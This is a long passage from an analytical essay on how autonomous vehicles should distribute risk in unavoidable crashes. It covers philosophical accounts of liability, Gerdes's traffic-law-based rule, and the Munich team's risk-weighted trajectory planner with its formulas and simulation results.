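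The latitude given to human drivers might also be only an excuse. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* draws on the distinction in Anglo-American law between an act that is justified and one that is wrong but excused. If Sherry is merely excused, her latitude does not extend to a programmer, who has time to think. This matters for carmakers that use human driving as a standard. Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress* (2021) describes a company guideline that measures automated systems against "model drivers". When another vehicle cuts in and a collision is almost impossible to avoid, the team first works out what such a driver would do. That method helps with a choice like Sherry's only if people agree on whether a model driver would save herself.

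The remaining argument for the occupant concerns who decides on the sacrifice. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre post on the tunnel problem, Roger Crisp argued from moral uncertainty that the car should be programmed to swerve, killing its occupant to save the child. Some people think a driver who kills the child to save herself commits an unjust killing, and others think she is entitled to do so, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong for her to swerve and die. A driver who wants to avoid doing wrong should therefore swerve. Readers objected that the comparison depends on the driver choosing to die. If the car makes that choice for her, her death is no longer self-sacrifice, and few people would approve of forcing it on her.

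The objection defeats Crisp's argument as he stated it, because although nearly everyone approves of a heroic act, that approval doesn't extend to an imposed one. But the objection gives no reason to favour the occupant over the child, who hasn't volunteered either. Both would rather live, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

### Who creates the danger

The usual argument for deciding against occupants is that they create the danger by riding in a car. Berkey notes that pedestrians pose no risk to others merely by using the road and cyclists pose little, while people who ride in cars impose substantial risks for their own benefit. Pedestrians have not agreed to bear those risks. He therefore thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm, though he does not defend this view in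 detail.

Kauppinen does, with an account adapted from the ethics of self-defence. In his sense, people are liable to a harm if they have lost the right not to suffer it. They need not deserve the harm or even be to blame. People are liable in an accident if they are at least minimally responsible for the risky situation. They are responsible in this way if they could have known that their action carried a non-negligible risk of creating the situation, they had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and they acted voluntarily. Anyone who can shift the risk should then normally shift it from people who are not liable to people who are.

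Kauppinen's examples show how this departs from minimising harm. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not steer towards him, although three people may die instead of one. If the three are instead marathon runners sent into traffic by misleading signs, he thinks she should spare them, because they could not have known of the danger. Coca-Vila similarly concludes that if ten young people run recklessly into the road, a car that can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist must hit them.

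On this account, the car should usually put more of the risk on an ordinary occupant than on someone outside. Kauppinen replaces Sherry with Jerry, whose carefully maintained automated car can hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine. Jerry chose to travel by car, so he is liable, but only slightly. Since the harm cannot be divided between him and the sunbather, Kauppinen suggests that the software could randomise, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering her. The figures are only an illustration, and 4/5 seems high for someone whose liability is low.

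Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry did nothing different from every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, and that Jerry resembles a manager who shares responsibility for what his staff do. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) adds that philosophers so firmly regard driving as a permissible way to impose risk that most would reject a theory that forbade it. Kauppinen's theory doesn't forbid driving, though, and a person who chooses a permissible activity can still be liable to bear the harm it causes before others do.

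A harder problem for Kauppinen is that his argument weakens as cars become safer. Jerry is liable only if the risk he creates is not negligible, but Kauppinen also reassures him that his chance of dying under the rule is minute. Both can be true, because even a tiny chance of very grave harm may not be negligible. But if cars become safe enough, taking a ride would create no more danger than many things people do without becoming liable for the consequences.

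Some occupants did not choose to be in the car. One of the readers who answered Crisp imagined a child passenger and asked why she should die merely because she was inside the car. Kauppinen does not discuss child passengers, but a six-year-old on the way to school meets none of his conditions. She doesn't understand the risk, had no alternative and did not decide to travel. Her parents made that decision, but if she is alone in the car, they would not be the ones to die. An adult whose disability rules out other transport, or a patient on the way to hospital, may not meet his condition about alternatives.

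The best response is to give such occupants the same claim as a pedestrian, which means an occupant weight of 1. A car might recognise a child, but it could not tell whether an adult had another way to travel. The presence of a child passenger is a good reason not to set the weight below 1, but it does not justify a higher one.

Responsibility can favour the occupant, as when someone steps in front of a car on purpose to make it swerve. Crisp suggests that if cars cannot recognise such people, perhaps all cars should drive on, to deter them. This would also kill children who had merely wandered into the road. Kauppinen thought that near-future cars would be unable to judge recklessness, because doing so requires reading minds, and considered having people drive in crowded areas, although this would cause more accidents overall. Engineers have since tried a cruder version, adding a term for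 responsibility to the formula the car uses to plan its path.

Belts, airbags and a steel frame lower the occupant's risk in many crashes, so an impartial rule will often send the car into a barrier to spare a pedestrian. It does so only when the occupant's expected harm is smaller than the pedestrian's. She could still complain, like the helmeted motorcyclist, that she is made to crash because she is better protected, but a rule that favoured her would give her a second advantage over someone who has no such protection.

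### People in other vehicles

The argument from creating danger is weaker when the other people at risk are in human-driven cars, because they create as much danger as the occupant or more. Berkey's main principle, which covers them, requires programmers to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to do otherwise. He counts reducing total deaths and injuries as such a reason and gives it priority over equality. He also assesses equality before anyone knows who will crash with whom. Assessed that way, a car that minimises total harm comes close to spreading risk equally, because most people are as likely to be in one position as another. An exception would be someone who always drives a particular road in the direction that the rule disfavours.

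Berkey's second case shows what an occupant preference could do. A small car with two people in it has stopped across a country road, and an automated SUV cannot stop in time. If the SUV hits the car, the car's passenger will almost certainly die. If it steers into a concrete wall, its own occupant has a 2% chance of dying and a 30% chance of serious injury. If it swerves across the other lane, it will probably avoid a collision and its occupant will probably be unhurt, but there is a 70% chance that an oncoming truck hits the stopped car, and then a 90% chance that both people in it die. A vehicle that considered only its occupant would swerve, although this leads to about 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 for steering into the wall.

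Berkey considers this unfair mainly because he expects automated cars to be a luxury at first, so an occupant preference would shift danger from richer people to poorer ones. Jalopnik had made much the same point about Mercedes, but treated it as a matter of publicity. Berkey asks readers to imagine that in crashes between automated and human-driven cars, people in the human-driven cars die five times as often, mostly because of how firms programmed the automated ones.

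An occupant of an automated car could reply that she has made the road safer for everyone by giving up driving, and so has earned a larger share of the benefit. Berkey accepts this for a world in which everyone could afford to switch, because people who still drove would be choosing to impose extra risk. He rejects it as long as many drivers cannot afford to switch, so his case against occupant priority depends on prices. He concedes that the inequality would be smaller if cheap driverless rides replaced car ownership, but the extra expected deaths on the country road would remain.

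Another reply is that even occupant-favouring cars would be so much safer than human drivers that everybody would gain. Berkey would accept such cars if the only alternative were to have no automated cars, but he thinks firms have the better option of building impartial cars and explaining to buyers how safe they are. He holds that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants. Once one firm has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to follow, because holding back would no longer change who bears the risk. The second firm's cars would still endanger other drivers, however, and Berkey himself would prefer a law.

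### Whose misfortune it is

Coca-Vila starts from criminal law's account of when harming someone is justified. By default, people bear their own misfortunes. The principle of autonomy, under which people answer for what they do with their freedom, lets a threatened person push the danger back onto whoever is responsible for it. This right is broad against a deliberate attacker and narrower against someone who was merely careless. The defence of necessity rests on the principle of solidarity, which sometimes requires an uninvolved person to put up with harm for another's sake. The defence applies only when the interest protected substantially outweighs the one sacrificed. One life never outweighs another in this way, and Coca-Vila refuses to add lives together.

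If a car's brakes fail and only mounting the pavement would save its occupant, the car must stay off the pavement, because the pedestrian there has nothing to do with the danger. This does not depend on the occupant having done anything wrong, so it would also apply to a child passenger, or to a school bus full of children.

In his next case, the occupant can survive only if the car enters an emergency braking lane where two children are playing in the sand. Here Coca-Vila reaches the opposite conclusion, that the car must enter the lane and kill them. He argues that the law should not always leave a danger with whoever is in its physical path. If a runaway lorry is heading for a parked SUV, the driver may pull away, even if the lorry then kills children behind the SUV, because moving one's own car is an ordinary use of one's freedom. Similarly, the road's designers provided the lane for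 vehicles that cannot stop, so the danger belonged from the beginning to anyone standing in it.

This does not make him a supporter of occupant priority, since a human driver with failed brakes could use the lane too. But the verdict conflicts with both the least-harm principle, which favours saving two people over one, and Kauppinen's account, on which an adult who chose to travel is slightly liable and small children are not. The best defence of the verdict is that everyone can know in advance where runaway vehicles go and keep away, but small children cannot know this, so the defence is weak in their case. If the occupant is also a child, Kauppinen's reason for favouring the two no longer applies, and the choice is between saving more lives and using the lane for its intended purpose.

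## Engineers' objections and the traffic-law rule

Crash rules assume that a car about to crash still has a choice and can predict roughly how each option would affect people. David Twohig, a former Waymo employee, called the trolley problem a myth in August 2026, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), from the French motoring site Caradisiac. In his view, an automated car would in theory always be able to prevent an accident. The site questioned this claim, asking "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

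Some academics share his impatience. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue that these dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. Most who write about the ethics disagree. According to *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, the dominant view is that automated cars will face such dilemmas. The paper cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich as an exception.

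### How rare crash choices are

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, has worked with colleagues at Ford on a rule for crash dilemmas. Even they expect such dilemmas to be extremely rare (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*).

Crash choices can be rare per mile and still happen often across a whole country. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites official figures of 39,254 US road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If a car faced a crash choice once in a billion miles, a rate invented for illustration, few drivers would ever meet one, but a fully automated US fleet would meet about 3,300 a year. Today's fleets are far smaller. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) mentions Waymo's first 200 million autonomous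 miles, and at the same rate its cars would probably not have met one in that distance.

The rarity of these crashes is a good reason to focus most safety work on other problems, but it doesn't justify leaving the car's response to chance. D'Amato and colleagues want developers to settle on a strategy in advance.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that imagined cases would be useful even if no car ever met one. Physicists use a law about ideal gases, which don't exist, because it describes real gases well enough. An imagined case can likewise test a principle. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and his co-authors call avoiding harm the main safety goal for any driver, so Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could accelerate into him, which would kill him but save the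 crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks it would be permissible for the car to brake instead, which suggests that the difference between killing and letting die matters too. The case doesn't refute De Freitas and his co-authors outright, because they wrote "main" goal, not "only" goal, but it shows that "avoid harm" is an incomplete instruction.

### Slowing down in time

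Cautious driving prevents many dilemmas. A car that slows beside a row of parked vans can usually stop if a child runs out, instead of having to choose what to hit.

Twohig's claim goes much further and, taken literally, is wrong. The Waymo in Scottsdale was stopped at a red light when a speeding SUV hit it. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes lists other ways a careful car can crash: someone runs a red light, a part fails, a tree falls or a sinkhole opens.

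Himmelreich's argument, as Keeling summarises it, is more careful. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, and a car moving fast enough to face one is unlikely to have enough control to decide who bears the harm. But a car can still steer around an obstacle when it is already too close to stop. Suppose the tyres can slow a car, or push it sideways, at 8 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road. From 50 km/h, the car needs about 12 metres to stop but only about 10 to move two metres sideways. From 100 km/h, it needs about 48 metres to stop and 20 to move sideways. If it first detects a person 30 metres ahead at the higher speed, it can't stop, but it can still steer around them, possibly into someone else. A real swerve takes more room than these figures suggest, because the car also has to straighten out. Even so, the gap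 between the distances needed to stop and to swerve widens with speed, and a car within that gap can face a dilemma and have enough control to make a choice.

### What the car can know

A planner cannot apply a rule that depends on facts its sensors don't supply. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always correctly count the people in front of them. Hölzer works on automated-driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral student.

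This objection defeats rules that rank people by such traits, at least for now. It also weakens any rule that needs exact chances of survival. Keeling defends trolley cases but accepts that Leben's algorithm assumes too much, because a car that is unsure how many people are involved cannot be sure of each person's chances of survival. The objection has less force against a least-harm rule, which can work with rough estimates.

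Sensor limits also affect some people more than others. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that training data may underrepresent some groups. A company that never compares how well its cars detect children and adults could sell a car that is more dangerous to children without intending to.

Gerdes puts more weight on the difficulty of prediction. Nobody can foresee what each road user will do or how a particular impact will turn out, so he considers it practically impossible for a car to work out instantly who would suffer least. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that because the car will know so little, the dynamics of braking and tyre grip always make braking in a straight line the least risky choice. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip used for turning is not available for braking, so a swerving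 car that fails to miss tends to hit harder. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default, and adds that a car leaving the road may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.

This is a strong case for braking when the car doesn't know what is beside it, but a weaker one when the sensors show that the next lane is empty. Notes to California's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues quote, say that ordinary care includes swerving when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that never swerved could therefore fall below the state's standard for human drivers. Davnall's rule also relies on comparing risks, though engineers would make the comparison once, in advance, instead of leaving it to the car.

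Nyholm and Smids think that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that both kinds of case raise the same question about value. Uncertainty affects the probabilities in Goodall's formula, but designers must still decide what the severity scores should measure, and trolley cases help them do that. Designers therefore still need a crash rule, even though poor prediction limits how precise it can be.

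### Gerdes's rule

Gerdes accepts much of this criticism, but he doesn't think engineers can ignore dilemmas. Some companies already build cars around rules about distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out one such system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. The rules include minimum distances, and if everyone followed them, nobody would collide. As Gerdes told Stanford HAI, a car with these rules would still do something in an unavoidable crash, whether or not its designers had chosen that behaviour.

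His own project began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of when, if ever, an automated car may break a traffic rule. D'Amato and colleagues answer that the traffic code is one part of a social contract among road users, which also includes court decisions and legal defences. The core of that contract is the duty of care that each road user owes to every other. A car must keep that duty to everyone, so it may not breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a specific traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and breaking the rule endangers nobody else.

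The permission to break a rule comes from the defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. A Texas appeals court has held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. Common practice does not justify breaking a rule, so Gerdes rejects the idea that automated cars should speed because people do. Some traffic rules call for judgment. Where the code lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

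To turn this into software, the engineers define boundaries around the car. The duty-of-care envelope marks the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object, given the speed, the road surface and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. The collision envelope lies inside it and consists of the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, a collision is imminent, and that person is the "imminent hazard".

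### A cyclist enters the lane

Suppose an automated car is on a two-lane road with a double yellow line that it may not normally cross, and a cyclist veers out of the bike lane just ahead. The planner works through its options in a fixed order:

1. It looks for a trajectory that avoids the cyclist, obeys the traffic code and keeps the full distance from everyone, including her. Braking may be enough.
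2. If it finds none, it accepts passing closer to the cyclist than it normally would, but still obeys the code and keeps its distance from everyone else.
3. If that fails too, it may cross the double yellow line, provided that nobody else comes inside the duty-of-care envelope and that it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
4. If an oncoming car rules this out, it stays in its lane, brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact, and hits the cyclist.

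At the last step, Gerdes departs from the rules that compare outcomes. Suppose staying in the lane gives the cyclist a 40% chance of dying, while crossing the line spares her but gives the occupant and the oncoming driver a 2% chance each. Under both the least-harm rule and Leben's rule, the car would cross the line. Under Gerdes's rule it would not, because the oncoming driver has obeyed the law and has no part in the conflict.

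Gerdes thinks people will trust automated cars more if they know that following the rules protects them. D'Amato and colleagues add that the rule avoids drawing new people into a crash, and they cite Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that rights take precedence over overall benefit. They also rely on a more doubtful premise, that a driver's ethical duties are only those the law defines. A fair social contract could require more than current law does. For example, it could require people to accept a 2% risk in someone else's emergency in return for the same protection in their own.

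### What the rule leaves open

The size of the duty-of-care envelope can determine whether the car hits the cyclist. A large envelope rules out swerving even when the oncoming car is some distance away, while a small one lets the automated car cross the line, which puts more of the risk on the oncoming driver. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overcautious envelope can rule out workable escapes, and they want its size to be guided by the law's idea of reasonable behaviour. But the model traffic code they cite requires only a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, without giving a number. Someone at the company has to choose one, and that choice will divide risk between cyclists and oncoming drivers even if nobody involved thinks of it as an ethical decision.

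Several lawful options may also remain. If two children run into the lane from opposite sides, the car can brake while steering slightly towards either of them. Both children are imminent hazards and neither manoeuvre endangers anyone else, so Gerdes's rule does not determine which way to steer. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* also requires the car to obey the traffic code and keep uninvolved people out of danger but, unlike Gerdes's rule, it then applies a further principle, equal shares of expected harm, to the remaining options.

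The 2022 rule also counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity. In 2016 Goodall criticised an earlier system by Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, in which the car tried to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would have made the crash much gentler. The 2022 rule does require the planner to soften a collision it cannot avoid, but sets no minimum chance of success for attempting an escape.

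Gerdes describes the car as settling the conflict with the person who created it, but the person in the car's path may not have created the conflict. In Dallas, for example, another car knocked a man into a Waymo. The definition of an imminent hazard also covers dangers the automated car caused by failing in its own duty of care. If the car approached a crossing too fast, a pedestrian there could count as the hazard, and the rule would still forbid the car to move the danger elsewhere.

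The rule can also protect occupants at a pedestrian's expense, although D'Amato and colleagues were trying to protect uninvolved people, not customers. They write that a car facing one collision will not intentionally create another, which seems to rule out steering into a barrier. In the three-option example, the car would then brake straight ahead instead of swerving into the barrier, which raises the pedestrian's chance of dying from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers the occupant's from 0.18 to zero. A planner that compared these two options by total risk would brake straight ahead only if its occupant weight were above about 1.7.

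### From dilemmas to everyday driving

In 2016 Goodall proposed risk management as a better way to study the ethics of automated cars. He still valued dilemmas as tests of a rule, but worried that critics could dismiss the whole subject by attacking the trolley problem. In one of his examples, a car calculates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether it should change lanes depends partly on how bad its designers consider each possible collision, so the choice is a moral one even if nobody faces certain death.

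Goodall found similar choices in two patents. In one, a car is stuck behind a truck and cannot see the traffic light. Moving left would give it a better view, at a small risk of hitting a vehicle it has not detected. In the other, a car in the middle lane of a freeway, between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Goodall presumes this is meant to make any crash less severe. The move may lower the total risk, but it shifts some of that risk onto the people in the small car without their agreement. The patents show that engineers had considered these choices, but they are not evidence of how any car on the road behaved.

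Speed raises the same issue. Goodall quotes US government figures from 2015 that value preventing one death at $9.4 million and saving one hour of a person's travel time at $13.30. At those values, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of delay. A designer who used them to choose a speed past parked cars would be trading pedestrians' safety for time that only the passengers save. Goodall also cautions against applying such values when someone is almost certain to die. He suggests making the weight on a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely, which would answer part of the complaint that a system that adds up risks will sacrifice individuals.

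To judge who may impose these risks, Goodall borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: do the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, did they have a say, and does the person deciding gain from exposing them? A manufacturer that made its customers safer by putting cyclists in more danger would do badly on all of these questions.

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) also turn from dilemmas to ordinary driving. They want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas*. These criteria are more useful than a trolley case for testing a car on a city street, but they can conflict. Braking hard for a pedestrian who might step out is safer for her but less comfortable for the passengers. The criteria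 also don't specify whose safety counts when a car moves away from a cyclist and towards oncoming traffic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) finds a similar gap in the United Nations' driving scenarios, which focus on outcomes that benefit everyone, such as avoiding a collision.

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use neural networks that learn from data. Keeling considers this a decisive objection to giving a car a formula for trolley cases, but not to using moral principles to judge how the car drives. The industry is divided over single "end-to-end" AI systems, and Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on them introduces risks. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* notes that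 training for such systems centres on copying human behaviour, and proposes teaching them to drive as a virtuous driver would. Their developers would then have to decide whose driving counts as virtuous and, for example, how much room a good driver leaves when passing a cyclist.

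## How a motion planner distributes risk

How much room to leave a cyclist is a question that a motion planner can settle by comparing risks. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich built a planner that works this way and released its formulas and code with *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Anyone can therefore check where it trades one person's safety against another's. At every time step, the planner does four things:

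1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user, including the automated car itself.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It applies a cost function to the trajectories in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, carries out the first part of it and starts again.

### From predicted movements to risk

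The planner generates trajectories by combining several sideways positions on the road with several target speeds and drawing a smooth curve from the car's current state to each combination. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on the same planner, uses two-second trajectories. Longer ones took more computing time without noticeably improving the driving.

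A neural network then predicts where the other road users will go, using a map of the road and up to two seconds of their past movement. For every tenth of a second, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it. The probability of a collision, p, is the part of this spread that overlaps with the space the car would occupy.

The harm estimate, H, runs from 0 to 1. The Munich team based it on US crash records, from which they estimated how likely a crash is to cause at least a serious injury (level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale). The main input is the sudden change of velocity that a road user undergoes in the crash:

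Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

A and B are the two road users, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which they come together, and the fraction divides it between them, with the larger part going to the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula turns this change into harm:

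H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, c₀ and c₁ are constants fitted to the crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The curve is S-shaped and rises from near 0 for gentle impacts towards 1 for violent ones. The team fitted it separately for people with and without a vehicle body around them, so the same change of velocity counts as more harmful to a cyclist than to a driver.

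This model already contains value judgments. It leaves out property damage, age and sex. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side of a car were worse than those on the passenger side, because the passenger seat is often empty. The team made the two sides equal so that the planner would not treat a front-seat passenger as less important than a driver.

The planner also cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle, and its formulas count each vehicle as one road user. In Berkey's Cliffside Road case, the bus with 31 people would count the same as the car with one occupant. A planner that seems impartial between road users can therefore give much less weight to each person in a fuller vehicle.

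The risk to a road user at any moment is p multiplied by H. Since this changes along the trajectory, the planner takes the highest value:

R_i(u) = max over t of p_i(u, t) · H_i(u, t)

In this formula, u is the trajectory, i is the road user and t is the time.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The four validity levels, from lowest to highest, contain trajectories that the car physically cannot follow, those that lead to a collision, those whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, R_max, and valid ones. To check a trajectory against R_max, the planner combines the car's risks from several road users with the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 together make 0.28. A limit of zero would stop the car from ever moving, because all driving carries some risk. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

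TUM's press release *Autonomous driving* (2023) describes a car behind a bicycle while a truck approaches in the other lane. The car waits until it can overtake at an acceptable risk to everyone. Geisslinger simulated a similar case with a slow scooter and heavy oncoming traffic. Without a risk limit, the car overtook because its cost function gave so much weight to maintaining speed. With the risk limit R_max set to one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about overtaking. The planner has to look far enough ahead for this to work, because with one-second trajectories it could not properly assess the danger before the manoeuvre began.

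When valid trajectories exist, the planner adds the costs of risk, mobility and comfort. When none exist, it considers only risk. The occupants' time can therefore outweigh somebody else's safety, but only below R_max. A higher limit lets the car impose more risk on pedestrians so that its occupants arrive sooner. The Munich team did not set a value for R_max because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

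### Four principles in one formula

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B · (J_B − J_R) + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M

Each J is a cost, and each w is the weight the designers give it. In the terms below, n is the number of road users, including the automated car, and Σ means the sum over all of them.

- J_B = (1/n) · Σ R_i is the average risk. It is lowest for the trajectory with the least total risk. The B stands for Bayes, the team's name for this principle.
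- J_E is the average difference in risk, |R_i − R_j|, over all pairs of road users. It is zero if everyone faces the same risk.
- J_M = (max H_i)^γ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term, because harms that are not multiplied by a probability are usually much larger numbers than risks.
- J_R = Σ r_i · R_i represents responsibility. The discount r_i is 0 for someone who did nothing to create the danger and always stays below 1. Because the formula subtracts J_R, it gives less weight to the safety of people who are responsible for the danger.

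The team used equal weights as an illustration. Geisslinger later took average weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm from an online survey of 247 people. Most respondents were men, and young Germans were overrepresented.

The journal version of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* adds three invented cases to show why its planner does not use a single principle. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm rather than give two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6. A planner that only equalised risk would choose certain worst harm for both people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one. A planner that only minimised the worst harm would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the worst harm for each person. The third case is less persuasive than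 the second, since many people would accept a certain moderate injury to escape a 50% chance of death.

Combining the principles avoids the absurd result in the second case, but not every result like it. Suppose one trajectory gives two road users risks of 0.1 and 0.3, another gives them 0.2 and 0.3, and the worst harm is the same. With equal weights, J_B and J_E add up to 0.40 for the first trajectory and 0.35 for the second. The planner would choose the second, which is worse for one person and better for nobody. In general, the planner can lower the weighted sum by raising the lowest risk whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on total risk. The survey weights avoid this problem.

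### Discounting the risk of those responsible

The responsibility term simplifies Kauppinen's idea that people who create a danger should bear more of it. The Munich planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. For traffic offences, it calculates the area that each road user can reach while obeying the rules, and treats a road user as responsible for a collision outside that area. It gives every motor vehicle a small discount because its mass makes the road more dangerous. It also accounts for who had room to avoid the crash, so the rear car is responsible for a rear-end collision.

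The team concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The planner also ignores age, so if a six-year-old ran into the road illegally, it would discount the risk to her as it would for an adult, although on Kauppinen's account she would not be responsible at all.

The preprint's formula also contains a mistake. The team meant to ensure that the planner would never try to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but the formula divides total risk by the number of road users, n, without also dividing the discount. With three road users, a pedestrian's risk enters J_B with a factor of one third. If her discount is 0.5, subtracting it leaves a factor of minus one sixth, so these two terms together reward the planner for endangering her. The problem gets worse in heavier traffic. With ten road users, any discount above 0.1 makes the factor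 negative. Geisslinger's dissertation corrects the mistake by dividing the discount by n as well, which gives the pedestrian in the three-user example a factor of plus one sixth.

### The three trajectories again

In the earlier example, a car could brake straight towards a pedestrian (A) or swerve towards a cyclist (B) or a barrier (C), and only death counted as harm. The Munich planner grades harm by severity, so the risks in that example now stand for probability multiplied by H, and each trajectory also needs a figure for its worst possible harm. Suppose this is 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. Without the responsibility term, and with all weights and the exponent set to 1, the costs are as follows.

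| Trajectory | Average risk (J_B) | Inequality (J_E) | Worst harm (J_M) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| C: swerve to the barrier | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The planner chooses C, which puts most of the risk on its own occupant. A selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, chooses A, where the occupant is safe and the pedestrian's risk is 0.40.

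Almost all of the gap between B and C comes from the worst-harm term, whose size depends on the exponent. Geisslinger chose the exponent by experiment, to bring the term into the same range as the others. This choice can change who gets hurt. With the survey weights and an exponent of 1, the planner still chooses C. With the same weights and an exponent of 20, the worst-harm term almost vanishes and the planner swerves towards the cyclist. Someone who knew the weights but not the exponent therefore couldn't predict what the car would do.

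Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The principles do conflict here, since total risk favours B and equality favours C. That alone is no reason to give up either principle, because people also hold conflicting values. But a weighted sum produces an answer even when the designers have no good reason for the weights, and the answer then looks better founded than it is.

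### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The Munich team tested three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner used the formula with equal weights and no responsibility term. The selfish planner counted only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner did not count risk.

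Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The automated car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other road users, especially vulnerable ones, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did.

The results were less clear for crashes that actually happened in the simulation. Total harm to outside road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, and the benefit to vulnerable road users no longer stood out. The team attributed this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The journal version, published in February 2023, has the same principles and number of scenarios as the preprint. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary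 by the Munich institute where Poszler works, likewise gives the main result in terms of risk, which is higher for vulnerable road users under the selfish planner.

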